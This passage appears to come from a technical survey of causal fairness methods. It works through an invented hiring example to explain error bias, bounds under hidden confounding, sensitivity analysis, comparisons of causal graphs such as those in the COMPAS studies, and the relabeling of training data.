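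If the model also knows each person's sex, it can correct for the test's bias. Women who failed the test now get a prediction of 14 percent, and the average predictions for men and women become equal. Ashurst and colleagues prove more generally that the gap in the predictions equals the gap in the data when the protected attribute is an input and training rewards accurate probabilities, for example by penalizing the squared error. The best prediction is then the average outcome among people with the same inputs, including the protected attribute, so averaging the predictions within a group gives that group's average outcome.

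This guarantee has three limits:

- It concerns averages. Talented women who passed the earlier test get a slightly lower prediction than before, 90.3 instead of 90.5 percent.
- It applies to probabilities, and a cutoff can undo it.
- It preserves the gap in the data whether or not that gap is fair. For the employer, scores that use the group have a gap of 0.216, and scores that don't have a gap of only about 0.124, because they cannot pass on the recruiters' preference directly.

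Including the attribute therefore helps when the outcomes are fair and the other inputs are biased, but when the decisions in the data are biased, it makes the model reproduce that bias. Using the attribute may also expose an employer to a claim of disparate treatment.

A model still reproduces some of the recruiters' preference when the group is missing from its inputs. In another example, human reviewers value mathematics and statistics degrees equally but give men one extra point and women one point less. A model trained on their scores is given only the degree, and 80 percent of the mathematicians are men while 80 percent of the statisticians are women. It learns to give mathematicians 5.6 points and statisticians 4.4. Sex had no effect on the reviewers' scores through the degree, but it has an effect of 0.72 points on the model's scores, because the degree now acts as a proxy for sex.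 An auditor who considers degrees a legitimate criterion would find nothing wrong, and the overall gap between men and women would have fallen from 2 points to 0.72.

The employer's scores show a mild form of this. Without the group entry, the value of a degree rises from 0.40 to 0.42, because having a degree is also a sign of belonging to a1. This raises the indirect effect on the scores from 0.08 to 0.084. Ashurst and colleagues recommend comparing the effect along each path before and after a model is introduced, and treating a path as suspicious if its effect has grown.

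One test of how common introduced disparities are used randomly generated causal models in which such disparities were possible. The gap grew by more than 0.01 in 20 percent of the models with yes-or-no predictions and in 16 percent of those with predicted probabilities. Real data don't come from random models, so these figures show only that the problem doesn't require an unusual setup.

### Error bias: from the data to the predictions

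Zhang and colleagues connect the two levels differently, by counting the classifier's mistakes. A mistake here is any prediction that differs from the recruiters' decision, even if the recruiters were wrong.

| Per 1,000 members of the group | a0 | a1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hired by the recruiters | 242 | 458 |
| False positives: only h hires them | + 90 | + 237 |
| False negatives: only the recruiters hired them | − 132 | − 75 |
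| Hired by h | 200 | 620 |

In a0, the mistakes lower the hiring rate by 0.042, and in a1 they raise it by 0.162. The difference between these two changes is the error bias, ε = 0.162 − (−0.042) = 0.204. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any classifier

DE_Dh = DE_D + ε.

For the employer, this is 0.42 = 0.216 + 0.204. The error bias equals the total contribution of the cutoff in Plecko and Bareinboim's decomposition, because the scores exactly match the hiring rates in the files. Their method also divides this total among the causal paths, but the error bias is easier to compute because it requires no causal graph or scores.

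The equation explains why clean data are not enough. If DE_D were zero, the predictions could still contain a gap as large as the error bias. Making the errors balance out is not enough either, because the gap in the data would then pass straight into the predictions. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about future applicants, their Theorem 1:

P(|DE_Mh| ≤ |DE_D + ε| + t) ≥ 1 − δ(t).

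The term δ(t) is the probability that the guarantee fails. It has to account for the fact that the algorithm chose h after seeing the data. An algorithm that can choose among many classifiers may find one whose gap in the files is unusually small by chance. So δ(t) grows with the capacity of the set of available classifiers, which is measured by its VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of records that classifiers in the set can divide into "hire" and "reject" in every possible way. For a linear boundary in nine attributes, d is 10. For an infinite set of classifiers,

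δ(t) = 4 [(2en⁺/d)^d + (2en⁻/d)^d] exp(−n⁺n⁻t²/n),

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of a1 and a0 members and e is about 2.718.

DE_D + ε is the gap in the predicted labels, so one can calculate it by running h on the files and comparing the two hiring rates, without the recruiters' decisions or the error bias. The theorem adds only the margin t, which is very wide. With d = 10, equal groups and t = 0.05, the theorem guarantees nothing below about 176,000 records, because δ(t) is above 1. The guarantee reaches 95 percent at about 181,000 records.

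The figure of 181,000 records is optimistic. The formula behind it, which is the same in the preprint and the conference paper, relies on an inequality with the factor exp(−2mt²) for a group of m people. The common textbook version of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's inequality has the same factor in front but exp(−mt²/8) in place of exp(−2mt²), and with it the employer would need about 3.7 million records. There are sharper inequalities than the textbook one, so the true requirement is below 3.7 million, but few employers have even 181,000 applicants.

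If there are only finitely many classifiers, the formula is

δ(t) = 4|H|² exp(−n⁺n⁻t²/n),

where |H| is their number. The steps of the proof actually give |H| instead of |H|². The invented employer has eight kinds of file, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible classifiers. With 2,000 files and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 0.18 by the published formula and 0.14 with the smaller factor. Applying the inequality once to the difference between the groups, as in the previous section, reduces it to about 0.10.

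A simpler solution is for the employer to test h on files that played no part in training, because h is then fixed in advance and its capacity no longer matters. With 2,000 fresh files, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.04 around the gap of 0.42. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that the bound is far too pessimistic. Even with 500 training records, the average gap in the relabeled data was within 0.007 of the average true gap. However, these are averages over a hundred datasets, which can hide larger errors in single ones.

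Because region is associated with group, the guarantee also covers only this employer's gap of 0.42, not the total effect of 0.35.

### Error rates along causal paths

Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same true outcome, a classifier select members of both groups at the same rate. It counts false positives as a share of the group's members who should have been rejected, whereas error bias counts them as a share of the whole group. In the hiring example, h accepts 44 percent of the a1 applicants whom the recruiters rejected, but 12 percent of such applicants from a0.

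When outcomes are yes-or-no, a classifier with equal error rates across groups cannot amplify the gap between them. Ashurst and colleagues show that the gap in the predictions is then the gap in the data multiplied by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, which is at most 1. But equal error rates don't guarantee that the classifier treats the groups alike. *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) gives an example in which race, a background characteristic and prior convictions always have the same value. One classifier uses only race, another only convictions, and a third only the background characteristic. All three have the same difference in error rates between the groups, although only the first discriminates directly.

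They therefore divide the difference in error rates into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The definitions resemble those for the overall gap, but apply only to people with a given true outcome. To measure the direct part of the false-positive difference, we take the 758 a0 applicants whom the recruiters rejected. The classifier predicts a hire for 90 of them. If we change the group entry in their files, it predicts a hire for 189, so the direct part is 99/758, or 0.13.

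The other two parts are harder to compute. They depend on the education that these rejected applicants would have had as members of a1, and the files don't show how that relates to the education they actually have. The earlier assumptions about the hidden factors behind education lead to different answers:

| Parts of the false-positive difference | One hidden factor for both groups | Two unrelated factors |
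|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Indirect | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Spurious | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The spurious part is negative because recruiters favor a1, so an a1 applicant they still reject is especially likely to lack a degree. Under the same causal graph, the data determine the indirect and spurious effects for the overall gap but not for the gap among people with a given outcome.

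Zhang and Bareinboim provide formulas for classifiers that don't use a mediator affecting the outcome. The classifier h does use one, so the formulas don't cover it. They conclude that even the direct part can't be estimated with their formulas for classifiers like h. But their condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the calculation with the 758 files shows that the direct part for a0 can be calculated from only the files and the classifier.

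Their experiment with simulated data shows why the division is useful. A classifier trained only for accuracy was right in 90.4 percent of cases and had a difference in false-positive rates of −0.476. The direct part of that difference was 0.381, in the opposite direction. When they required the total difference to be half as large, −0.238, accuracy stayed the same, but the direct part rose to 0.620 because the algorithm had added direct discrimination to offset the other parts. When they instead required each part to be half as large, the total difference was the same, the direct part fell to 0.191, and accuracy was 90.1 percent. An organization that tries to equalize error rates without examining the causal paths may therefore increase direct discrimination, the kind courts are most likely to condemn.

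### Language models that generate text

An ordinary classifier predicts an outcome for an applicant whose education and background are given, but a language model asked to invent an applicant also generates the education and background. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes this difference in terms of the causal model's equations: a classifier replaces only the equation for the outcome, whereas a generative model may replace all of them.

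Plečko compares the gap in the real world with the gap in generated data by exchanging the equations in three steps, first the one for the outcome, then those for the mediators, and finally those for the protected attribute and the confounders. Each step can change the direct, indirect and spurious effects, so there are nine terms. For a classifier, the six terms from the last two steps are zero.

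Suppose a language model makes hiring decisions exactly like the invented recruiters, but in its stories membership in a1 raises the chance of a degree by 0.4 instead of 0.2. The indirect effect is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 instead of 0.08, and the whole increase comes from the equation for education. Correcting how the model makes hiring decisions would not remove this increase. As with the direct and indirect effects, the contribution of each equation can depend on the order in which the analyst exchanges the equations.

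A method for removing such effects appeared in October 2026. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, consider an analyst who needs fictional applicants to test an employment service. The analyst supplies a person's sex and age, and the model writes a story that includes education, employment and salary. The analyst wants sex to have no direct effect on employment or salary, but accepts differences that result from education. The method has five steps:

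1. A language model identifies the attributes in the request.
2. A statistical model estimates how these attributes are distributed in a real population, for example from census data.
3. The program takes a causal graph from a library or has a language model propose one.
4. The analyst chooses which effects to remove and which mediators to accept. The program changes the population data accordingly.
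5. The program draws the missing attributes from the changed data and puts them into the prompt as fixed facts. The language model writes the story around them.

Requests can also run backward, such as a request for the sex of a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree, a full-time job and a salary of $52,000. If the analyst removes every effect of sex on the other attributes, the answer depends only on age. Okanović and colleagues prove this, assuming the graph is right. They also prove that in forward requests, two people of the same age get the same distribution of education, employment and salary regardless of sex. The method does this by giving everyone the distribution of one chosen group, so the choice of group affects all the stories.

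They tested the method with four language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three American surveys and one artificial population. When they removed all effects, the 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they accepted effects through education, part of the salary gap remained, as intended. When they removed no effects, the stories matched the effects in the real population better than stories from ordinary prompts or from prompts that contained the relevant probabilities.

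The similar results for all four models are not very surprising, because the statistical program chooses the attributes and the language model only has to repeat them correctly. The method can therefore be used with models whose inner workings are secret, but it does not change the models themselves. The evaluation covers only attributes that another language model could extract from the stories as categories, so it would not detect stories that described men as ambitious and equally paid women as helpful.

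## How far the result depends on the assumed model: bounds, sensitivity analysis and rival graphs

The employer's total effect of 0.18 is correct only if region is the only thing that connects ethnic group with hiring, apart from the effects of group membership itself. An analyst who doubts this assumption can drop it and compute the range of values the effect could still have, which is called partial identification. The range is often too wide to be informative, so the analyst can then use sensitivity analysis to find how badly the assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Both methods start from a causal graph, and a different graph can give a different answer from the same data.

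### Bounds without assumptions about confounding

Suppose the employer never recorded region, and we want to know how many people it would hire if everyone belonged to a1. According to the files, recruiters hired 458 of the 1,000 applicants who really belong to a1. Nobody observed how many of the 1,000 a0 applicants they would have hired as members of a1, and that number could be anything from 0 to 1,000.

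| If everyone belonged to | Hires on file | Hires nobody observed | Share of all 2,000 hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 458 | 0 to 1,000 | 0.229 to 0.729 |
| a0 | 242 | 0 to 1,000 | 0.121 to 0.621 |

The total effect is lowest when the first share is as low as possible and the second is as high as possible: 0.229 − 0.621 = −0.392. It is highest in the opposite case: 0.729 − 0.121 = 0.608. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990.

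For a yes-or-no outcome, the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1 without any data. The files halve this range but always leave it exactly 1 wide, because each person has one potential outcome that nobody observed. The range therefore always includes zero, and more files do not make it narrower.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. If nobody would lose the job by moving from a0 to a1, the total effect cannot be negative. A second assumption is that if everyone belonged to the same group, whichever group that was, people now in a1 would be hired at least as often as people now in a0. The effect then cannot exceed the observed gap of 0.216. Both assumptions are true of the invented employer, and together they leave a range from 0 to 0.216. But the first assumes that nobody is harmed by belonging to a1, which may be the question an auditor was hired to answer.

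### Bounds that use the graph

Wu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure for any graph and any of the causal measures, provided that every variable has a finite number of values. They build on a method that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl published in 1994. The difficulty is that the hidden factors could be any combination of things, such as luck, family and health. But if group membership is the only recorded cause of a hiring decision, the hidden factors can affect the decision only by placing a person in one of four classes.

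| Response function | As a member of a0 | As a member of a1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rejected | rejected |
| 1 | rejected | hired |
| 2 | hired | rejected |
| 3 | hired | hired |

An analyst can therefore replace the hidden factors with a response-function variable, which records only the class their values belong to. For the employer without data on region, the calculation has four steps.

1. Write down the unknowns. There are eight, one for the share of applicants in each combination of group and response function. Let q(a0, 1), for instance, be the share who belong to a0 and have function 1.
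2. Turn the data into equations. An a0 applicant whom the recruiters hired must have function 2 or 3, so q(a0, 2) + q(a0, 3) = 0.121. In the same way, q(a0, 0) + q(a0, 1) = 0.379, q(a1, 1) + q(a1, 3) = 0.229 and q(a1, 0) + q(a1, 2) = 0.271.
3. Express the measure in the same unknowns. The total effect is the share of people with function 1 minus the share with function 2.
4. Find the largest and smallest values of this expression that satisfy the equations, with no share below zero. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves.

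The maximum is 0.379 + 0.229 = 0.608, reached when all rejected a0 applicants and all hired a1 applicants are in class 1. The minimum is −(0.121 + 0.271) = −0.392. These bounds are the same as before because a graph in which a hidden factor may affect both group and hiring adds no constraints.

The method becomes useful when the analyst assumes more. Even if there is again no hidden confounding, the individual total effects for a0 applicants from region 0 are not identifiable, because nobody observes the same person's education in both groups. The degree also has four response functions: a person may never get one, get one only as a member of a1, get one only as a member of a0, or get one in either group. According to the files, 30 percent have a degree as members of a0 and 50 percent would have one as members of a1, so the share who would have one in either group can be anything from 0 to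 30 percent.

| Share with a degree in either group | Effect for an a0 applicant with a degree | Effect for an a0 applicant without one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.10 | +0.214 |
| 15% | −0.10 | +0.300 |
| 0% | −0.30 | +0.386 |

In every model that fits the data, the applicant without a degree would have had a better chance as a member of a1. The applicant with a degree might have had a better or worse chance, depending on the model.

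Wu and colleagues draw one of three verdicts from such ranges. A decision is fair if the whole range lies within the tolerance τ of zero, and discriminatory if the whole range lies beyond it. Otherwise, the data do not determine the answer. With τ = 0.05, the verdict is discriminatory for the applicant without a degree and undetermined for the applicant with one.

They tested the method on artificial data with four yes-or-no variables. In the first dataset, one hidden factor affected all four. The true effects for four kinds of people all lay within their bounds, but each pair of bounds was exactly 1 apart. For one group, the bounds were −0.455 and 0.545, and the true effect was 0.151. Bounds this wide are no better than those obtained without a graph, and the true effects could hardly have fallen outside them.

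The gain was large on the second dataset, which had independent hidden factors. An earlier method put a path-specific effect between −0.261 and 0.266. The new bounds were 0.177 and 0.184, around a true value of 0.179. With a tolerance of 0.1, this changed an undecided case into a clear finding of discrimination. On the Adult data, the bounds became narrower for six of eight groups, each with a shared age bracket, education level and marital status. By the rule above, four groups showed discrimination, one did not, and three remained undecided.

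These bounds treat the frequencies in the data as exact, so in a small sample their endpoints are uncertain too. The number of unknowns also grows quickly. In the hiring example with region recorded, the degree depends on two yes-or-no variables and has 16 response functions, while the hiring decision depends on three and has 256. If hidden factors could connect all four variables, there would be 2 × 2 × 16 × 256 = 16,384 unknowns. Wu and colleagues note that only the variables responsible for the identification problem need response functions, which often makes the calculation much smaller.

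### Sampling models that fit the data

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Saeyoung Rho, Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim search the same space of possible models by drawing from it at random. Their procedure also accounts for sampling error and uncertainty about the graph.

1. Run FCI on the data to find the compatible graphs, and discard those that contradict background knowledge.
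2. For each remaining graph, treat every hidden factor as a variable with a limited number of values. For four yes-or-no variables that hidden causes link together, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough to reproduce any joint distribution of the variables and any value of the measure.
3. Assign a random hidden value to every record, and choose random equations that reproduce the records.
4. Draw a new hidden value for each record. A value is more likely if it is common in the current model and if the equations turn it into that record.
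5. Choose new random equations that fit the new hidden values. Then count how many records have each value, and draw new probabilities for the values based on these counts.
6. Compute the discrimination measure in the resulting model, and go back to step 4.
7. Pool the results from all graphs, sort them, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent.

They discarded the first 2,000 rounds, whose results still depended on the random start, and kept the next 4,000. To check whether the process had settled, they compared a share known from the data, such as the rate of positive outcomes in one group, with the same share in the sampled models. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values.

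Rho and colleagues interpret a 95 percent interval as containing the result of 95 percent of the models that could have produced the data. But the share of models in each part of the range depends on how the procedure samples them. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, point out that we can learn the ends of the range from data, but not how probable the values inside it are. Those probabilities come entirely from the prior, which the analyst chooses before seeing the data.

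In the example of the employer without data on region, suppose the analyst considers all values of the two unobserved hiring shares equally likely. The 95 percent interval for the total effect then runs from −0.28 to 0.50, and a million more files would not widen the interval, although every value from −0.392 to 0.608 fits the files perfectly. An auditor who needs a guarantee should therefore report the lowest and highest values, which Rho and colleagues also suggest as an approximation to the worst case.

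### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Few people believe that hidden confounding is either absent or as strong as possible. Sensitivity analysis covers the cases in between. The analyst sets a limit on the strength of a hidden factor, computes the bounds, and raises the limit until the conclusion changes.

A common choice is a limit Γ on how closely the hidden factor may be tied to group membership. In region 0, 400 applicants are in a1 and 600 are in a0, so the odds of being in a1 are 0.67. If Γ is 1.5, the odds among people who share the same value of the hidden factor can range from 0.67/1.5 = 0.44 to 0.67 × 1.5 = 1. If Γ is 1, the hidden factor is unrelated to group membership, so there is no confounding.

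The employer can compute these bounds for its total effect by hand. Recruiters hired 35 percent of the a1 applicants from region 0. With Γ = 1.5, they might have hired as few as 0.35/1.5 ≈ 23 percent of the region's a0 applicants if those applicants had been in a1, or as many as 0.35 × 1.5 = 52.5 percent. When most people get the job, a tighter limit applies, because the share of rejected people can't shrink by more than a factor of Γ either. Repeating this for both groups in both regions gives the following ranges.

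| Limit Γ on the hidden factor | Possible total effects |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 0.18 |
| 1.2 | 0.117 to 0.240 |
| 1.5 | 0.040 to 0.310 |
| 2 | −0.057 to 0.394 |
| none | −0.392 to 0.608 |

The range first includes zero at Γ = 1.68. The analyst can judge whether this is large by comparing it with the strength of a recorded factor, such as region. Region changes the odds of belonging to a1 from 1 to 1.5 in one half of the population and to 0.67 in the other, so its strength on this scale is 1.5. To explain away the whole effect, a hidden factor would have to be more closely associated with group than region is, and also predict hiring as well as Γ allows. Region is a weak predictor of hiring by comparison, and accounts for only 0.036 of the gap.

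*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) extends this approach to direct, indirect and spurious effects. These effects are harder to bound because their definitions set the protected attribute to two values at once, whereas sensitivity models handle one intervention at a time. The paper therefore writes each effect as a sum of single-intervention terms, which it bounds, and a term that can be computed from the data. It allows for hidden factors that connect the protected attribute with the outcome, the mediators or the confounders.

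The bounds can also guide the training of a classifier. Schröder and colleagues tested this on artificial data with hidden confounding, where a neural network trained only for accuracy had a direct effect between 0.06 and 0.14. Training the network to avoid discrimination, on the assumption that there was no hidden confounding, still left an average direct effect between 0.05 and 0.06, and the effect varied a lot between training runs. Penalizing the worst value within the bounds instead brought it to between 0.00 and 0.01. They also predicted the prison sentences of American drug offenders. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, and the one trained with the bounds predicted similar sentences for both.

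Nobody knows the true effects in the prison data, so only the artificial data can show whether the method works. In the artificial data, the bounds contained the true effect once Γ was large enough. In a real case, researchers must judge whether a given Γ is large enough, because the hidden factor is unmeasured.

Sensitivity analysis is often only a final check, partly because most methods must recompute the bounds from scratch for every new dataset and every value of Γ. Javurek and colleagues trained a neural network on many artificial datasets for which they had computed the bounds. Given a new dataset, the network returns bounds for many strengths of confounding at once, orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. It bounds the average outcome under an intervention, from which one can calculate a total effect, but it does not bound direct or indirect effects.

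### Errors in the records themselves

Hidden confounding is only one way for an analysis to go wrong. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, study three others:

- The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for the one of interest, as when a company predicts performance reviews because it cannot measure how good its employees are.
- The records may leave people out, as when a bank knows only whether the people to whom it lent money repaid it.
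- Some other policy of the same organization may influence the outcome. If a bank charges one group higher interest, more members of that group will fail to repay, and their failures will then seem to justify refusing them loans.

They examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. All had at least one of these problems, and about 60 percent had all three.

Their method assumes that the auditor has only the protected attribute, the outcome and the prediction. The auditor includes the suspected error in a causal graph and chooses how common it may be. Software then finds the lowest and highest possible values of a fairness measure. Like the method of Wu and colleagues, the software uses response functions, but it also handles equations in which unknowns are multiplied together. Its bounds are valid even if it stops before finding the tightest ones.

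Small errors were enough to make some measures useless. For a classifier trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds, the difference in error rates could reach its maximum possible value if up to 5 percent of the outcomes were wrong and up to 5 percent of the population were missing. Across the 14 datasets, demographic parity was the most robust measure. This is unsurprising, since it compares only predictions and wrong outcomes cannot affect it.

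The invented classifier h behaves in the same way. Its false-positive rates, 0.44 for a1 and 0.12 for a0, differ by 0.32. Suppose the recruiters' decisions are a proxy for whether applicants were suitable, and 5 percent of them (100 files) are wrong. The true difference could then be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.45, depending on which files are wrong. The gap in h's own hiring rates stays at 0.42 whatever the errors.

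Fawkes and colleagues also warn that sensitivity analysis can mislead. In data on reoffending, the recorded outcome misses people who committed a crime without getting caught. The researchers removed one arrow from the graph, which meant assuming that this recording error didn't depend on a person's other attributes. That assumption made the result look precise, because it let them calculate one of the error rates exactly. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others afterward, to show which assumption produced the result.

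### What the graph determines

Leaving an arrow out of the assumed graph can distort the result more than a hidden factor does. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) compared the two problems in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, using 10,000 artificial loan applicants. In one version of the data, being a woman directly lowered an applicant's chance of getting a loan. They measured the share of applicants whose predicted decision would change if their sex changed along forbidden paths only.

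| Analysis of the same classifier | Share of decisions that would change |
|---|---|
| Correct graph | 0.430 |
| Correct graph, strongest hidden factor tested | at least about 0.21 |
| Graph with one superfluous arrow | 0.445 |
| Graph without the arrow from sex to the loan decision | 0.012 |

The limit for acceptable harm was 0.05. The estimated harm stayed far above this limit even with the strongest hidden factor tested, but the classifier passed when a single arrow was removed from the causal graph. When it is unclear whether an arrow belongs in the graph, it is therefore safer to keep it.

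Two studies of COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending in Broward County, show the same problem in real data. Rho and colleagues learned a graph with FCI and refined it using background knowledge. They ruled out, for example, that a criminal record could influence a person's race, and they allowed hidden common causes wherever these were possible. The resulting graph has no causal path from race to the score. The graph alone therefore sets the direct and indirect effects of race to zero, and the whole gap of 0.254 in the share of high scores counts as spurious, with a 95 percent interval of 0.235 to 0.277. The interval is narrow because the spurious effect now equals the observed gap, which can be computed directly from the data. For sex, where the graph does leave a path through other variables, the interval for the indirect effect ran from −0.058 to 0.174.

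Plecko and Bareinboim assumed the standard fairness model instead. They found a statistically significant direct effect of race on the program's prediction, but none on whether people reoffended. The direct effect on the prediction came mostly from a small minority of defendants.

The two studies differ in more than the graph.

| | Rho and colleagues | Plecko and Bareinboim |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | African-American and all others | white and non-white |
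| Outcome | whether the score, from 1 to 10, is above 5 | the program's prediction, with a separate analysis of a cutoff at 50 percent |
| Other variables in the analysis of race | charge, prior offenses | charge, prior offenses, juvenile offenses, age, sex |

One study groups Hispanic defendants with white defendants, while the other groups them with African-American defendants. The studies' numbers could therefore have differed even if both had used the same graph. Rho and colleagues themselves say that defining race as Hispanic versus others would have produced entirely different results.

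But coding cannot explain why one study found no direct effect, because its graph has no path from race to the score. Such a graph gives a direct effect of zero whatever the groups, cutoff or data. The standard fairness model allows a direct effect, but it rules out Rho and colleagues' explanation of the gap by assuming that race and the score have no hidden common cause.

There are reasons to doubt both results. Race probably does influence a person's number of prior offenses, since police and courts may treat people of different races differently. Rho and colleagues' own introductory example includes an arrow from race to criminal record for this reason. The direct effect that Plecko and Bareinboim found may run through questionnaire answers that COMPAS uses but that are missing from the public data, so it need not mean that the program responds to race itself.

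Rho and colleagues argue that even their spurious effect is unfair. If the gap arises from where people live, a program that can infer a defendant's zip code may use it to give African-Americans higher scores. Both studies thus suggest that something may be wrong with the program, but an investigator would look for different things depending on which study they followed. Rho and colleagues' method can combine several graphs, but they used only one for each attribute. Running it on a set of graphs that included arrows from race to prior offenses and to the score would have been more informative.

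A study of heart failure compares graphs more directly because it holds the data fixed. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of sex on death among 299 patients, using one graph drawn up with a medical expert and another learned by FCI.

| Effect of sex on death | Expert's graph | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|
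| Direct | −6.88% | +3.17% |
| Indirect | −4.48% | +5.03% |

Both effects change sign, but this may be due to chance, because the study has few patients and the standard deviations under the expert's graph were above 39 percent. The expert's graph is also a questionable benchmark, because it comes from one person and the medical literature, and it contains cycles, which the formulas do not allow.

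The learned graph also differs from the expert's in a way that does not depend on these noisy estimates. In the expert's graph, sex affects death through several variables. In the learned graph, only ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat) is still a mediator, and the others are confounders. Since diabetes or kidney function cannot influence a patient's sex, this looks like the familiar mistake of treating mediators as confounders. FCI also found only 7 of the 27 connections in the expert's graph. The best of the four algorithms that Nagesh and colleagues tried found 10.

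### How much authority a finding should carry

Zanna and colleagues argue that the weight an institution gives to a causal finding, which they call its "causal authority", should not exceed what the evidence supports. Their principle of "causal humility" requires analysts to disclose the assumptions that matter, keep the finding open to challenge by people who favor another plausible graph, accept "unresolved" as a legitimate result, and match any action to the strength of the evidence.

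The Causal Card has six entries: the claim and its context, the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, how stable the finding is across alternatives, its status, and what the institution did in response. The status can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. It applies to a single claim, because the same graph may support one claim well and another badly.

Their example card covers the three graphs they learned from the Adult data. The PC algorithm found a direct path from sex to income and several indirect ones. A second algorithm found only the direct path from sex, and none from race. FCI found just one path whose direction was certain, from marital status to income. No path from a protected attribute appeared in all three graphs, so they classify the finding as assumption-sensitive or unresolved. They add that nobody should claim or deny discrimination based on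 one of these graphs alone.

Kareem and Çeliktaş are more worried that an institution will choose its graph after seeing the results. They propose that a bank publish its graph and a list of the paths it considers acceptable before it starts using a classifier. The signed record of every decision would include a digital fingerprint of the graph, and a tamper-evident log would let auditors detect later changes. They could then tell if the bank responded to a sex discrimination complaint by redrawing the graph so that the effect runs through an acceptable variable.

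The log would prevent one kind of manipulation, but it would also preserve an omission made at the start. In the paper's experiment, a bank that left out the arrow from sex to the loan decision would get a harm rate of 0.012. Someone other than the bank should therefore be able to challenge the graph before it takes effect.

The Causal Card has the opposite weakness. It encourages analysts to compare graphs, but there is no general rule for which graphs are plausible enough to include. An institution accused of discrimination could add implausible graphs until every claim was left unresolved. Zanna and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and they have not yet tested whether auditors or managers would use the cards as intended. The two proposals would work better together, provided the institution had to commit in advance to rival graphs that outsiders had helped choose.

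### What an auditor should report

An auditor should first report the facts that need no causal assumptions: the gap, its margin of error, how the records code the protected attribute and the outcome, and who is missing from them. Each causal claim should then have its own entry, with the graphs the auditor used, the range of values under weaker assumptions, and the weakest violation that would overturn the claim. The strength of a violation, such as Γ = 1.68, means little to most readers unless the auditor compares it with a recorded factor. If the claim depends on whether a graph includes a particular arrow, the auditor should state who decided to include it or leave it out, and why.

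For the invented employer's recruiters, the entries could look like this.

| Claim | Result | What could overturn it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters hire members of a1 more often | gap of 0.216, give or take 0.041 | errors in the files | stable |
| Belonging to a1 raises the chance of a job | 0.18, and above zero up to Γ = 1.68 | a hidden factor tied to group more closely than region is | stable against factors as strong as region |
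| Of this effect, 0.10 is direct and 0.08 runs through degrees | 0.18 and 0 if recruiters respond to family connections instead of degrees | a hidden cause of both degrees and hiring | assumption-sensitive |
| An a0 applicant from region 0 with a degree would have had a better chance as a member of a1 | −0.30 to 0.10 | a different link between her actual education and the education she would have had | unresolved |

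The third claim would be the easiest to settle with further work. Researchers could send recruiters applications that differ only in the degree. No experiment can settle the fourth, but this does not clear the recruiters of discriminating against that applicant. If there is no hidden confounding, their direct preference for a1 still put her at a disadvantage of 0.10.

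## Why removing discrimination from the data may not remove it from predictions

An employer that finds discrimination in its files may correct them and train a classifier on the corrected version. The classifier's predictions can still be discriminatory because of its error bias. This happens for the invented employer even after the simplest correction, which changes only some of the recorded decisions.

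### Relabeling the files

Massaging, a method by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, edits the labels, the recorded decisions that a classifier learns to predict. It relabels the most promising rejected applicants from the disadvantaged group as hired and the least promising hires from the other group as rejected, until both groups have the same hiring rate. In the employer's data, this takes 108 changes in each group. Afterward, 350 of the 1,000 applicants in each group are labeled as hired.

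| Region, degree | a0: hired before | a0: hired after | a1: hired before | a1: hired after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 0, yes | 45% | 55% | 55% | 38.5% |
| 1, no | 15% | 15% | 25% | 0% |
| 1, yes | 55% | 100% | 65% | 65% |

Suppose the employer trains a new classifier on the relabeled files without using ethnic group as an input. In these files, 76 percent of the graduates from region 1 are labeled as hired, but only 46 percent of those from region 0. The classifier therefore selects all graduates from region 1 and nobody else, 420 people from a1 and 200 from a0. Although the training data has no gap, the predictions have a gap of 0.22, slightly larger than the recruiters' original 0.216.

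If the employer includes the group, the new classifier hires 420 people from a1 and 380 from a0, a gap of 0.04. But it produces this small gap by hiring a0 graduates from region 0 and rejecting a1 graduates from the same region. Its direct effect is −0.18, as large as that of the original classifier h but in the opposite direction.

### When a check on edited data is valid for new applicants

Zhang and colleagues treat the edited dataset, D*, as a sample from a changed causal model, M*. The employer trains a classifier h* on D* and can check it for discrimination there, but new applicants still come from the real population M. Whether the check is valid for these applicants depends on which equations the editing changed. If the employer edited only the labels, the argument has four steps.

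1. M* has the same equations for A, Z and W as M. Only the equation for Y is different.
2. When the employer puts h* to work, h* replaces the equation for Y. This removes the only difference between the two models, so M*_h* and M_h* are the same model.
3. Theorem 1, the earlier bound on a classifier's gap, applies to M*, D* and h*. With probability at least 1 − δ(t), the true gap of h* in M* is at most |DE_D* + ε*| + t, where ε* is the error bias of h* measured against the edited labels.
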